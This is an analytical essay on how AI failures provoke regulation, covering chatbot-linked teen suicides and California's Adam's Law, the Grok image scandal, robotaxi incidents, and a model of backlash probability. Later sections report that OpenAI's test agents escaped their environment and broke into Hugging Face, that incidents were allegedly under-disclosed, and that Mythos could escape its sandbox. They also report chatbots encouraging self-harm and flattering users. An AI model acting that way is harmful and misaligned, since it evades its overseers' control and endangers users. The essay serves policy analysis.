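| Take reasonable measures against simulating romance, claiming to be human or producing sexual material | Characters posed as a lover and a real person | Setzer |
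| Take reasonable measures against encouraging disordered eating or attempting to diagnose illness | Neither case turned on this | Goes beyond both |
| Stop targeting advertisements with what children say in chats, and stop selling their data | None | Goes beyond both |

If a company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family that wanted to sue. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

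The duty to warn parents is weaker than the publicity suggested. When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the statute lets the company give the child a direct way to reach 988, the national crisis line, instead of alerting parents. The company need only consider telling a parent, and only if the parent's account is linked to the child's, though Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents. Even under this law, the Raines might have received no warning if they had not linked their accounts.

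Legislators had reason to be cautious about alerts. The June 2026 version would have required notice within 12 hours whenever a child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in a week, 1,500 of them show clear signs of suicidal intent, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would send 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so about seven in eight would be wrong. These rates are invented, but any attempt to detect a rare danger among a very large number of users has the same problem. A teenager who learns that the software reports jokes and song lyrics may also stop confiding in it, or switch to a chatbot that doesn't report anything.

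Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for minors, but most of the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. Unless legislators fix this, apparently neither law will require companies to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexual material from them during those six months. SB 243's protocol for suicidal users stays in force throughout.

### Who shaped the text

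OpenAI opposed AB 1064 in 2025 and supported Adam's Law in 2026, and in between it tried to write the rules itself through a ballot measure. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had fought AB 1064, which Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. The company and the group then prepared rival California ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into one proposal that required age checks and parental controls and banned advertising aimed at children, as Common Sense Media (2026) announced. Other child safety groups objected to loopholes and to a company drafting its own regulation, and the two sponsors put the measure on hold. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework.

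The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026), one version imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, and several versions allowed families to seek punitive damages. The final law includes neither provision. It requires audits every two years instead of every year, and companies with revenue under $500 million need none before 2032. The attorney general will receive summaries of the audits and can ask for a full report only for cause. An earlier version would also have given researchers access to audit data.

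Late amendments narrowed families' right to sue under Adam's Law. Families can now sue under it over crisis protocols, default settings, harmful answers and unlawful advertising during chats, but not over age checks, audits or the sale of their children's data. They can still sue under other laws, as the Raines did. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to the governor in the week of the amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman's attempt affected the text.

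OpenAI's influence is easier to trace in the rules on memory. The June version would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. The final text lets a company give 16- and 17-year-olds a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations if it has controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses" of memory and argued that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns over time. That may be true, but the Raines blame memory for deepening their son's attachment to ChatGPT, and memory also makes the product more useful and harder to leave.

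Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the negotiations. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. The exemption is partial. A company that excludes minors avoids the risk assessments, audits, time limits and crisis rules for children, but it must still determine its users' ages, or else apply the children's protections to everyone, and publish a description of how it does so. The exemption is also open to any other company that excludes minors, as Character.AI now does for open-ended conversations.

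Excluding minors may be the cheapest way for a small company to comply, so the law could partly bring about the ban that Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid. The law will also affect adults. Under California's draft standards for checking age, a user's own word is not enough, so someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may have to show identification or let software estimate their age from their face.

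### Other states and Congress

Legislators elsewhere introduced far more chatbot bills than they passed. In November the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 bills in 37 states. The August edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws, but five of these, including SB 243, date from 2025. Adding Adam's Law makes about 12 laws in 2026, or roughly one for every ten bills. That is lower than the one in six for American gun bills, though the chatbot bills had less than a year to pass and two were still awaiting the New York governor's decision in August.

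Unlike the gun laws, nearly all of these laws tighten the rules. Republicans sponsored the laws in Georgia and Nebraska, and Democrats sponsored those in Colorado, Hawaii and Washington. Most require regular disclosure that the chatbot is a machine, restrict what it can say to minors, and set out what must happen when a user mentions suicide. Several also limit chatbots that imitate human emotion. Neither party has an organised group of voters who want chatbots to be less careful with children, although some companies want narrower rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes companies trying to word state bills to exempt some of their main products.

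Congress has moved more slowly. By August the House had passed the KIDS Act, which includes mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of continuous use, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Senate committee had approved the CHATBOT Act, by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, which would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls the bill an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive free speech challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. California's law could face the same challenge.

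### How common are suicidal conversations?

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company based these figures on conversations classified by its own software, and warned that such rare cases are hard to detect and measure. It did not publish a figure for minors.

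The figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. About 12.8 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2023, according to the federal government's annual drug use and health survey, and many people now tell a chatbot thoughts they would once have kept to themselves. The same caution applies to deaths among users. About 727,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide, or 14,000 a week. If a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT and its users die by suicide at the average rate, about 1,400 of them die this way every week, for reasons that may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Altman made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview and said that ChatGPT had probably failed to save those people.

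The evidence against the chatbots in the Raine and Setzer cases is the transcripts, which show what the chatbots wrote at moments when a careful person would have got help. The fact that someone used a chatbot before dying is not evidence against it. Transcripts in which a chatbot persuaded someone to call a friend rarely become public, because nobody sues over them.

Research on whether chatbots help or harm people in distress points both ways:

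- In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a purpose-built therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or waited. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with that condition, more than in the waiting group. But staff monitored the conversations, and the trial excluded people in acute danger of suicide.
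- In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, published in 2024, 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The researchers had no comparison group and relied on what the students told them.
- A study by Ryan McBain and colleagues, published on the day the Raines sued, put 30 questions about suicide to three leading chatbots 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but their replies to less extreme questions were inconsistent.
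- Stanford researchers, whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Users trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

None of these studies measured suicides, and a product that helps most unhappy people could still be dangerous to a few. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Those tests are much harder than ordinary conversations, but if even one in 100 of the 1.2 million people received a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week, far more than have appeared in any lawsuit.

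People under 18 account for fewer than one in 20 American suicides, but nearly all of Adam's Law applies only to them. The 23-year-old in Texas would have been covered only by the general protocol in SB 243. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked legislators to extend the bill to all users, but they limited it to children. Adults have a stronger claim to privacy and to talk about what they like, and time limits or messages to parents would make little sense for them. But the duty not to encourage self-harm would make as much sense for adults as for children.

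### Grok: millions of images and no single victim

At the end of December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. X had just added a button that let anyone edit an image with Grok, and the chatbot posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The number of victims is uncertain because the group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not check whether the people in them had consented.

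Governments reacted within days. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and Bonta opened another in California on 14 January. X then said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

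New rules followed the scandal, but they had been drafted before it. In February British ministers brought into force a law, passed by Parliament in 2025, against creating intimate images of adults without their consent. They had promised in December, before the wave of images, to ban "nudification" tools. The US Senate voted unanimously on 13 January to let victims of such images sue the people who make them. It had passed the same bill in 2024, but the House did not take it up.

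No single victim came to represent the scandal. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued his AI company, but most reports described women and children in general. The harm was spread across many people but stood out because the images were public, appeared within days of each other, and could be counted by anyone with access to X. Suicidal conversations may do more damage, but they are private, so the public learns of them one family at a time. A harm can change a rule without one famous victim if enough of it happens in public at once.

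### Which rules came from the deaths

The draft, speed, text and comparison tests give these cases different roles.

| Rule | Draft | Speed | Text | Elsewhere | Likely role of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls, 2025 | Work under way, according to OpenAI | 7 days after the Raines sued | Close match | Meta added similar controls | Raine: accelerator |
| SB 243, 2025 | None known before Garcia sued | 3 months to a bill, 12 to a law | Close match to Garcia's complaint | New York and Utah acted earlier | Setzer: main cause in California; Raine: accelerator at most |
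| Adam's Law, 2026 | AB 1064 and the ballot measure | 12 months | Matches both cases, adds data and advertising | About 11 other state laws in 2026 | Raine: accelerator for safety duties, justification for the rest |
| British law on intimate images, 2026 | Parliament had passed it | Weeks | Close match | The US Senate revived an old bill | Grok: accelerator |

Adam's Law would probably exist in some form without Adam Raine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of its authors, introduced AB 1064 before he died, and when Newsom vetoed that bill, he committed to a new one. But the Raines gave legislators a reason to act, and few wanted to vote against them. The family's lawsuit also made it harder for OpenAI to keep opposing regulation.

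The comparison between states is weaker evidence. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions American cases from California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Texas. By September 2026, three of these five states (60%) had a chatbot law on the tracker, as did 12 of the other 45 (27%). With only five states in the first group, one more or one fewer law would change its figure by 20 points, and the Texas legislature held no regular session in 2026. It may be more striking that 37 states had bills, since most of them had no widely reported death of their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) links the bills to several high-profile incidents, and a legislator in Nebraska or Idaho could read the Raines' complaint as easily as one in Sacramento. The same chatbot is also available to teenagers in every state, whereas the wrongful arrest in Detroit concerned one city's police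 and changed the rules for them.

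## Which failures are prone to backlash, and whether that can be foreseen

Tay's racist tweets, a Belgian man's suicide and Sewell Setzer's death all made international news, but only Setzer's death led to a chatbot law. To predict which failures will bring restrictions, a developer needs a definition of "prone to backlash" that distinguishes such cases without relying on what happened afterward.

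### What counts as backlash-prone

A failure mode is backlash-prone, for a given product in a given place, if the probability b that one occurrence sets off a backlash is above some threshold, say one in four. A backlash here means restrictions, lawsuits or a withdrawal that follows within two years and that public anger helped to bring about. Birkland suggests two years as the period for the effects of focusing events. The threshold is arbitrary, but a company that writes one down can check its guesses against it later.

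The probability b has two parts:

b = k × r

Here k is the chance that the public learns of the failure, and r is the chance of a backlash once it does. For years, k was low for false face matches. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams almost five years before anyone reported the arrest, so the anger her case might have caused could not affect the rules.

For the invented delivery robots, suppose the public hears of 80% of entrapments and half of those lead to a backlash. Then b is 0.4, and entrapment is backlash-prone. With one entrapment every five years, the chance of a backlash in any year is about 8%. For a bump, suppose k is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in 1,000, so b is 1 in 100,000. With 2,000 bumps a year, the yearly chance of a backlash is 2%. If r were 1 in 100, that chance would be 18%, more than twice the figure for entrapments, even though each bump would still be far below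 the threshold for being backlash-prone. Waymo lost access to California freeways in roughly this way, after many harmless wrong turns into closed lanes.

Severity measures the harm a failure does, not the reaction to it. The Belgian man's death was as severe as a failure can be for one person, and no chatbot law followed. An embarrassing failure gets attention, and perhaps ridicule, but doesn't move anybody to restrict the product. Tay is a borderline case because Microsoft withdrew it, but nobody forced the company to, so "embarrassment" describes the episode better than "backlash".

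### Eleven cases compared

The table covers the main incidents in the three domains. "Inhuman mistake" means a mistake that no careful person would make. "Permit power" means that an official could withdraw the company's permission to operate. "Bill drafted" means a bill or rule against the same danger. "Organised opposition" means a family, campaign group or city government pressing for restrictions. "No" means none known. Several entries rest on allegations that no court has tested.

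| Case | Named victim | Child | One company to blame | Inhuman mistake | Concealment | Permit power | Bill drafted | Organised opposition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Tests suspended |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Permits suspended |
| Waymo hits a child, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Some | Investigations only |
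| Waymo in closed lanes, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Some | Freeway ban |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Police rules, settlement |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | Alleged | No | No | Yes | Lawsuit, no new rule |
| Tay, 2016 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No new rule |
| Belgian man, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Alleged | No | No | No | No | No new rule |
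| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alleged | No | No | No | Yes | California law |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alleged | No | No | Yes | Yes | Second California law |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Abroad | Yes | Yes | Blocks, laws in force |

Seven of the eleven cases led to a new rule or restriction, and no single feature appears in all seven and in none of the other four. Four of the seven had a named victim, compared with one of the other four. The presence of an inhuman mistake distinguishes the two groups slightly better, since it occurred in six of the seven and two of the other four. Blame that falls on one company is common in both groups.

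Whether somebody had a means of acting, a factor outside the accident itself, comes closest to separating the incidents that changed rules from those that didn't. In all seven cases that changed rules, somebody already had or soon acquired such a means: a permit to withdraw, a drafted bill, or a group with lawyers and the patience to keep going. Nobody had one after Tay or the Belgian man's death. Somebody did after the Santa Monica collision and Dillon's arrest, but neither has changed a rule, so a means of acting seems to be necessary but not sufficient.

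Responses also come faster when an official can suspend a permit. Arizona and California suspended Uber and Cruise within weeks, whereas Setzer's mother waited about a year after her lawsuit for a law, and Robert Williams waited more than four years after his arrest for a settlement. An official can suspend a permit without a legislative majority, and because that explanation is clear, this is probably the most reliable lesson in the table.

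The DMV restricted Waymo over the closed lanes but not over the child its car had hit. The car had braked for the child, and a careful driver might have done no better. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that Gill Whitehead of Oxford University, speaking at a conference in Dublin in June 2026, described society's "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected more regulation if companies seemed "off the pace" in reducing the risks. A child victim may therefore add to anger at a failure that people already think the company should have prevented, without causing that anger alone. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the discussion, listed timing, public pressure, the media and the way shocks combine as reasons why the biggest event doesn't always lead to rules.

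Eleven cases can prove very little. Both cases without a means of acting are among the four that led to no new rules, but two cases picked at random would both land there about 11% of the time (6 in 55). That would be weak evidence even for an idea chosen in advance, and this one came from looking at the table. Eight features can form 255 "any one of these" groups, so at least one was likely to fit well by chance. The cases also aren't independent, because Adam's Law built on the bills that Setzer's death helped to start. The table includes only incidents that became famous, and whoever fills in a column such as "inhuman mistake" already knows how each case ended.

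### A break-in with no injured person

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents reached five customer datasets and no other customer-facing material. A forecast based on injuries would have predicted very little reaction, but the reaction was large.

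OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

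The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that made it news. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents inside red teaming or other structured testing. The break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu, who had just won a post in the party's leadership, wanted it passed before the session ended.

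A rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft its sponsors published in June. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new audit and incident-reporting duties. One sponsor now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

OpenAI changed its own practice sooner, though no law required it to. It said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and it delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

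State officials relied mainly on laws they already had. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and in September California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened an investigation. On 16 November Bonta sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, after disclosing only 27. If a judge agrees, OpenAI will appear to have concealed incidents, and the appearance of concealment made Cruise's position much worse.

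State law allows fines of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, which could cost the company far more. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit".

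California's new AI laws and proposals have earlier origins. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI systems, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Legislators had introduced both in 2025. Later that month he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. The resulting proposals, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include mandatory testing and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI that designs its own successors. These are recommendations that legislators would have to pass.

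The Trump administration had also become stricter before July. After the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, the administration briefly used export controls to force the company to disable the model, and asked OpenAI to hold back one of the two models later involved in the break-in (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

The break-in was very likely the sole cause of Bonta's investigation and of most of OpenAI's changes. It at most sped up the audit laws, and it gave new support to the governor's proposals, which were an old plan. The response counts as a backlash because public alarm helped bring about lawsuits, even though no one was injured. One company had admitted responsibility, and no careful employee would break into another firm to pass a test. Bills and campaigners were ready. No official had an ordinary permit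 to suspend, which may be why 118 days passed between OpenAI's announcement and California's lawsuit.

Earlier AI hacking did more damage than July's incident but caused less alarm. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. It also notes that Anthropic had reported in April, in a 244-page document, that Mythos could escape its test environment. The essay suggests that July's incident drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. That explanation seems right but incomplete. People could also blame a human criminal for the Mexican case and an inattentive operator for the Tempe crash, but there was no such person between OpenAI's agents and the company.

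### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI call an accident like this a warning shot, meaning a failure serious enough to alarm governments but limited enough to leave them time to act. They disagree about whether governments will act.

Kahn and Forlini report that some AI security experts had expected it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" before policymakers acted. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight look politically unfeasible now and may become discussable only after a concrete failure. Mario Herger, a technology analyst quoted by Cuthbertson (2025) in *It's going to take a catastrophic event*, set a much higher threshold in 2021, at an attack that kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros. Two teenagers' deaths were enough to prompt California's chatbot laws, so Herger's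 threshold is too high for narrow rules, but it may still be about right for a rule that would stop companies from building more powerful models.

The campaigner Holly Elmore (2025) thinks it is a fantasy to expect accidents to bring easy support for AI regulation. "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone," she writes in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*. On this view, an accident doesn't persuade people who have never heard the argument it is supposed to confirm.

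*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours halting work on more powerful AI, proposes conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough to matter. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and people must attribute it to AI and direct their anger at AI development. A workable policy must also already be available. The essay tests pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure against these conditions and finds weaknesses in each. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, governments might buy more AI for defence. It concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

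The essay leaves autonomous rogue systems for later work, and the Hugging Face break-in belongs to that class. Judged by the essay's conditions, the break-in was sudden and plainly attributable to AI, but it was less visceral because it didn't cut power or close petrol stations.

Some people explained the incident away. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, complained in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that "the PR spin is a little too clean", because OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible. Others reached the opposite conclusion to regulators. Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused requests that looked like hacking, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for open models without such restrictions. American legislators split in the same way after mass shootings,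 with some concluding that more people should carry guns.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, said, "These are our warning shots." Joni Ernst, a Republican, responded to the general case for slowing down by saying China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its economy (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

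*Warning shots* argues that governments need not wait for an accident before acting on AI. Disasters usually threaten other people, so politicians can wait for them, but an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too. It adds that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. A reader objected that most people change their beliefs because of emotion and seldom because of abstract predictions. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition shows that a government can act on studies alone, but that ban cost the city almost nothing, while limits on the country's most valuable companies would cost a great deal.

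As of early December 2026, the evidence favours those who doubted that strong rules would follow. Congress has passed nothing, and the earliest bill offered in response exempts accidents during tests. It is still early, though. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the Hugging Face break-in is less than five months old. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, expected the break-in to have an effect in combination with the alarm over Mythos, not by itself. That fits research showing that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates.

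### What developers could have known

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI conceded in August that it might have reacted sooner to some of the warning signs, Axios reported. Most of the developers had better clues about the accidents than about how the public would react to them.

| Backlash | Clues beforehand | Reasons to expect less | Could the company have foreseen a backlash? |
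|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Engineers knew that the software delayed hard braking | Arizona's governor had welcomed the tests | Partly |
| Cruise | Officials were hostile and had already halved its fleet | The exact accident was very rare | Yes, especially if staff hid anything |
| Waymo, closed lanes | A recall for the same fault five months earlier | Nobody had been hurt | Yes |
| Robert Williams | Studies and city bans had warned of false matches | The public knew of no wrongful arrest | Partly |
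| Sewell Setzer | The Belgian man's death | That death had led to no law | Partly |
| Adam Raine | Garcia's lawsuit and a pending California bill | Few | Yes |
| Grok images | Britain had promised to ban "nudification" tools | Few | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Agents had escaped from test environments before | Earlier AI hacking had drawn little response | Partly |

The last row is the hardest to judge fairly. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that AI developers had long expected such an incident. Saunders, in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But a manager who asked in June whether the public would care could have pointed to Mexico, where the theft of hundreds of millions of records had barely made the news. Precedent was a poor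 guide in the Setzer case too. A company that studied the Belgian death in 2023 would have learned that chatbots can be involved in suicides, but would have wrongly concluded that legislators would not act.

Everyone who fills in such a table knows the outcome, which can make it seem more foreseeable than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each outcome had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who had been told that the British won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment he told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

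Hindsight also affects judgments of blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought the risk justified it. Others learned that a flood had happened, and more than half judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The judge or jury in California's case will face a question much like the second group's.

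An earlier warning doesn't by itself show that a company could have foreseen a scandal. Suppose a safety team lists 200 ways its product could cause a scandal, each with a 1% chance of doing so in the next two years. On average, two will happen. After each, a lawyer can produce the memo that listed it and ask why the company did nothing, and the memo will look damning. But the other 198 risks looked just as worrying and didn't happen, so the lawyer would need the whole list to judge whether the team could have foreseen the scandal. In his interview with Cuthbertson, Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, compared AI incidents to plane crashes, whose causes are usually obvious only afterwards.

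Companies can also make the opposite mistake and get used to warnings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI an idea from studies of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to its rubber seals on earlier flights, and each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, its staff had many chances to get used to it. A long list of warnings with no disaster can therefore mean either that the danger was small or that the company was lucky, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

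Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before release that the product has failed and write down the chain of decisions that led to the failure. They acknowledge that their cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often. Pre-mortems also readily produce vivid stories, so staff would need to attach a probability to each one and keep a record of the forecasts that turned out wrong.

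A company can know several of the eight features before release. It can look up whether an official could suspend its permit, whether a legislator has a bill ready, and who is campaigning against the product. It usually knows whether children use the product, and it decides whether to hide an accident. It can't know whether a victim's family will speak in public and keep campaigning for a year, as Megan Garcia did. Juliana Peralta's family, who blamed the same app for her death, didn't sue for almost two years.

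## Whether testing should aim to prevent a backlash

A developer that can pick out some backlash-prone failure modes still has to decide whether they deserve extra testing. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. One vivid failure can bring restrictions on an AI system.
2. Those restrictions can cost the public more than the failure did.
3. Testing can make the failure rarer.
4. So developers should weigh the cost of the restrictions, as well as the direct harm, when they decide what to test.

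The argument concerns losses to the public. A company's own losses give it a motive to prevent a backlash, but nobody outside the company has to accept those losses as a reason to prevent one.

Let h be the direct harm of one failure, b the probability that it sets off a backlash, and C the net cost to the public of the restrictions that follow. On average, the failure costs the public

h + b × C.

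For the invented delivery robots, an entrapment has an h of 100 minor injuries and a b of 0.4. Bumps and entrapments together do harm equal to 2,020 minor injuries a year, compared with 3,000 for cars making the same deliveries. If a backlash banned the robots for a year and cars replaced them, the ban would add harm equal to 980 minor injuries. Counting the possible ban, the harm from an entrapment would be 100 + 0.4 × 980 = 492 minor injuries, nearly five times its direct harm.

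### Whether restrictions are likely enough to matter

Most vivid failures bring no new rule. Robots went on delivering food in Chicago after crashing into two bus shelters, and no law changed because of Tay. When legislators react, they may loosen the rules, as many American states did after mass shootings. b and C are also guesses, so a company could choose values that justify testing for whatever would embarrass it most.

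But the argument requires only a fair chance that an incident will lead to restrictions. Robotaxis and other products that need official permission face that risk, as Uber and Cruise found. The premise is weaker for chatbots, which have no permit to suspend.

A good safety record may not lower the probability of a backlash much. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) contrasts Waymo's reported safety record with a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and 61% said they would be afraid to. Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001) reviews work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked people how 45 invented news events would affect their trust in nuclear power. Many said that an accident at a plant in another state would affect it strongly. Careful staff training, or a year without safety problems,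 would do little. Real news may move people less than they predict, but a company probably can't rely on millions of uneventful miles to protect it after a bad crash.

### What a restriction costs: RAND's 2017 model

A ban does harm when people replace the banned product with something more dangerous. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution creates hazards of its own, so nobody can be cautious about everything at once.

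RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to count the cost of too much caution about self-driving cars in November 2017, four months before Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that compares road deaths in a future with autonomous cars and a future without them. In simplified form, the deaths in one year are

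M × [(1 − s) × p + s × a],

where M is the number of miles driven, s is the share that autonomous cars drive, p is the number of deaths per mile in cars with human drivers, and a is the same figure for autonomous cars. The user chooses how these change over the years. The user also decides whether autonomous cars make people travel more, and whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements.

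More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars 10% safer than human drivers, driving a tenth of the miles, would have prevented 1% of those deaths, or about 370. Cars 90% safer, driving 80% of the miles, would have prevented 72%, or about 26,600. Large gains therefore require cars that are both much safer and widely used. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two ways to reach that point.

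| | Launch early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average driver | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve by driving, so they are nearly perfect five years before the cautious launch. From 2040 the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, and most of the remaining difference comes from how many people use them. Launching early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves tried.

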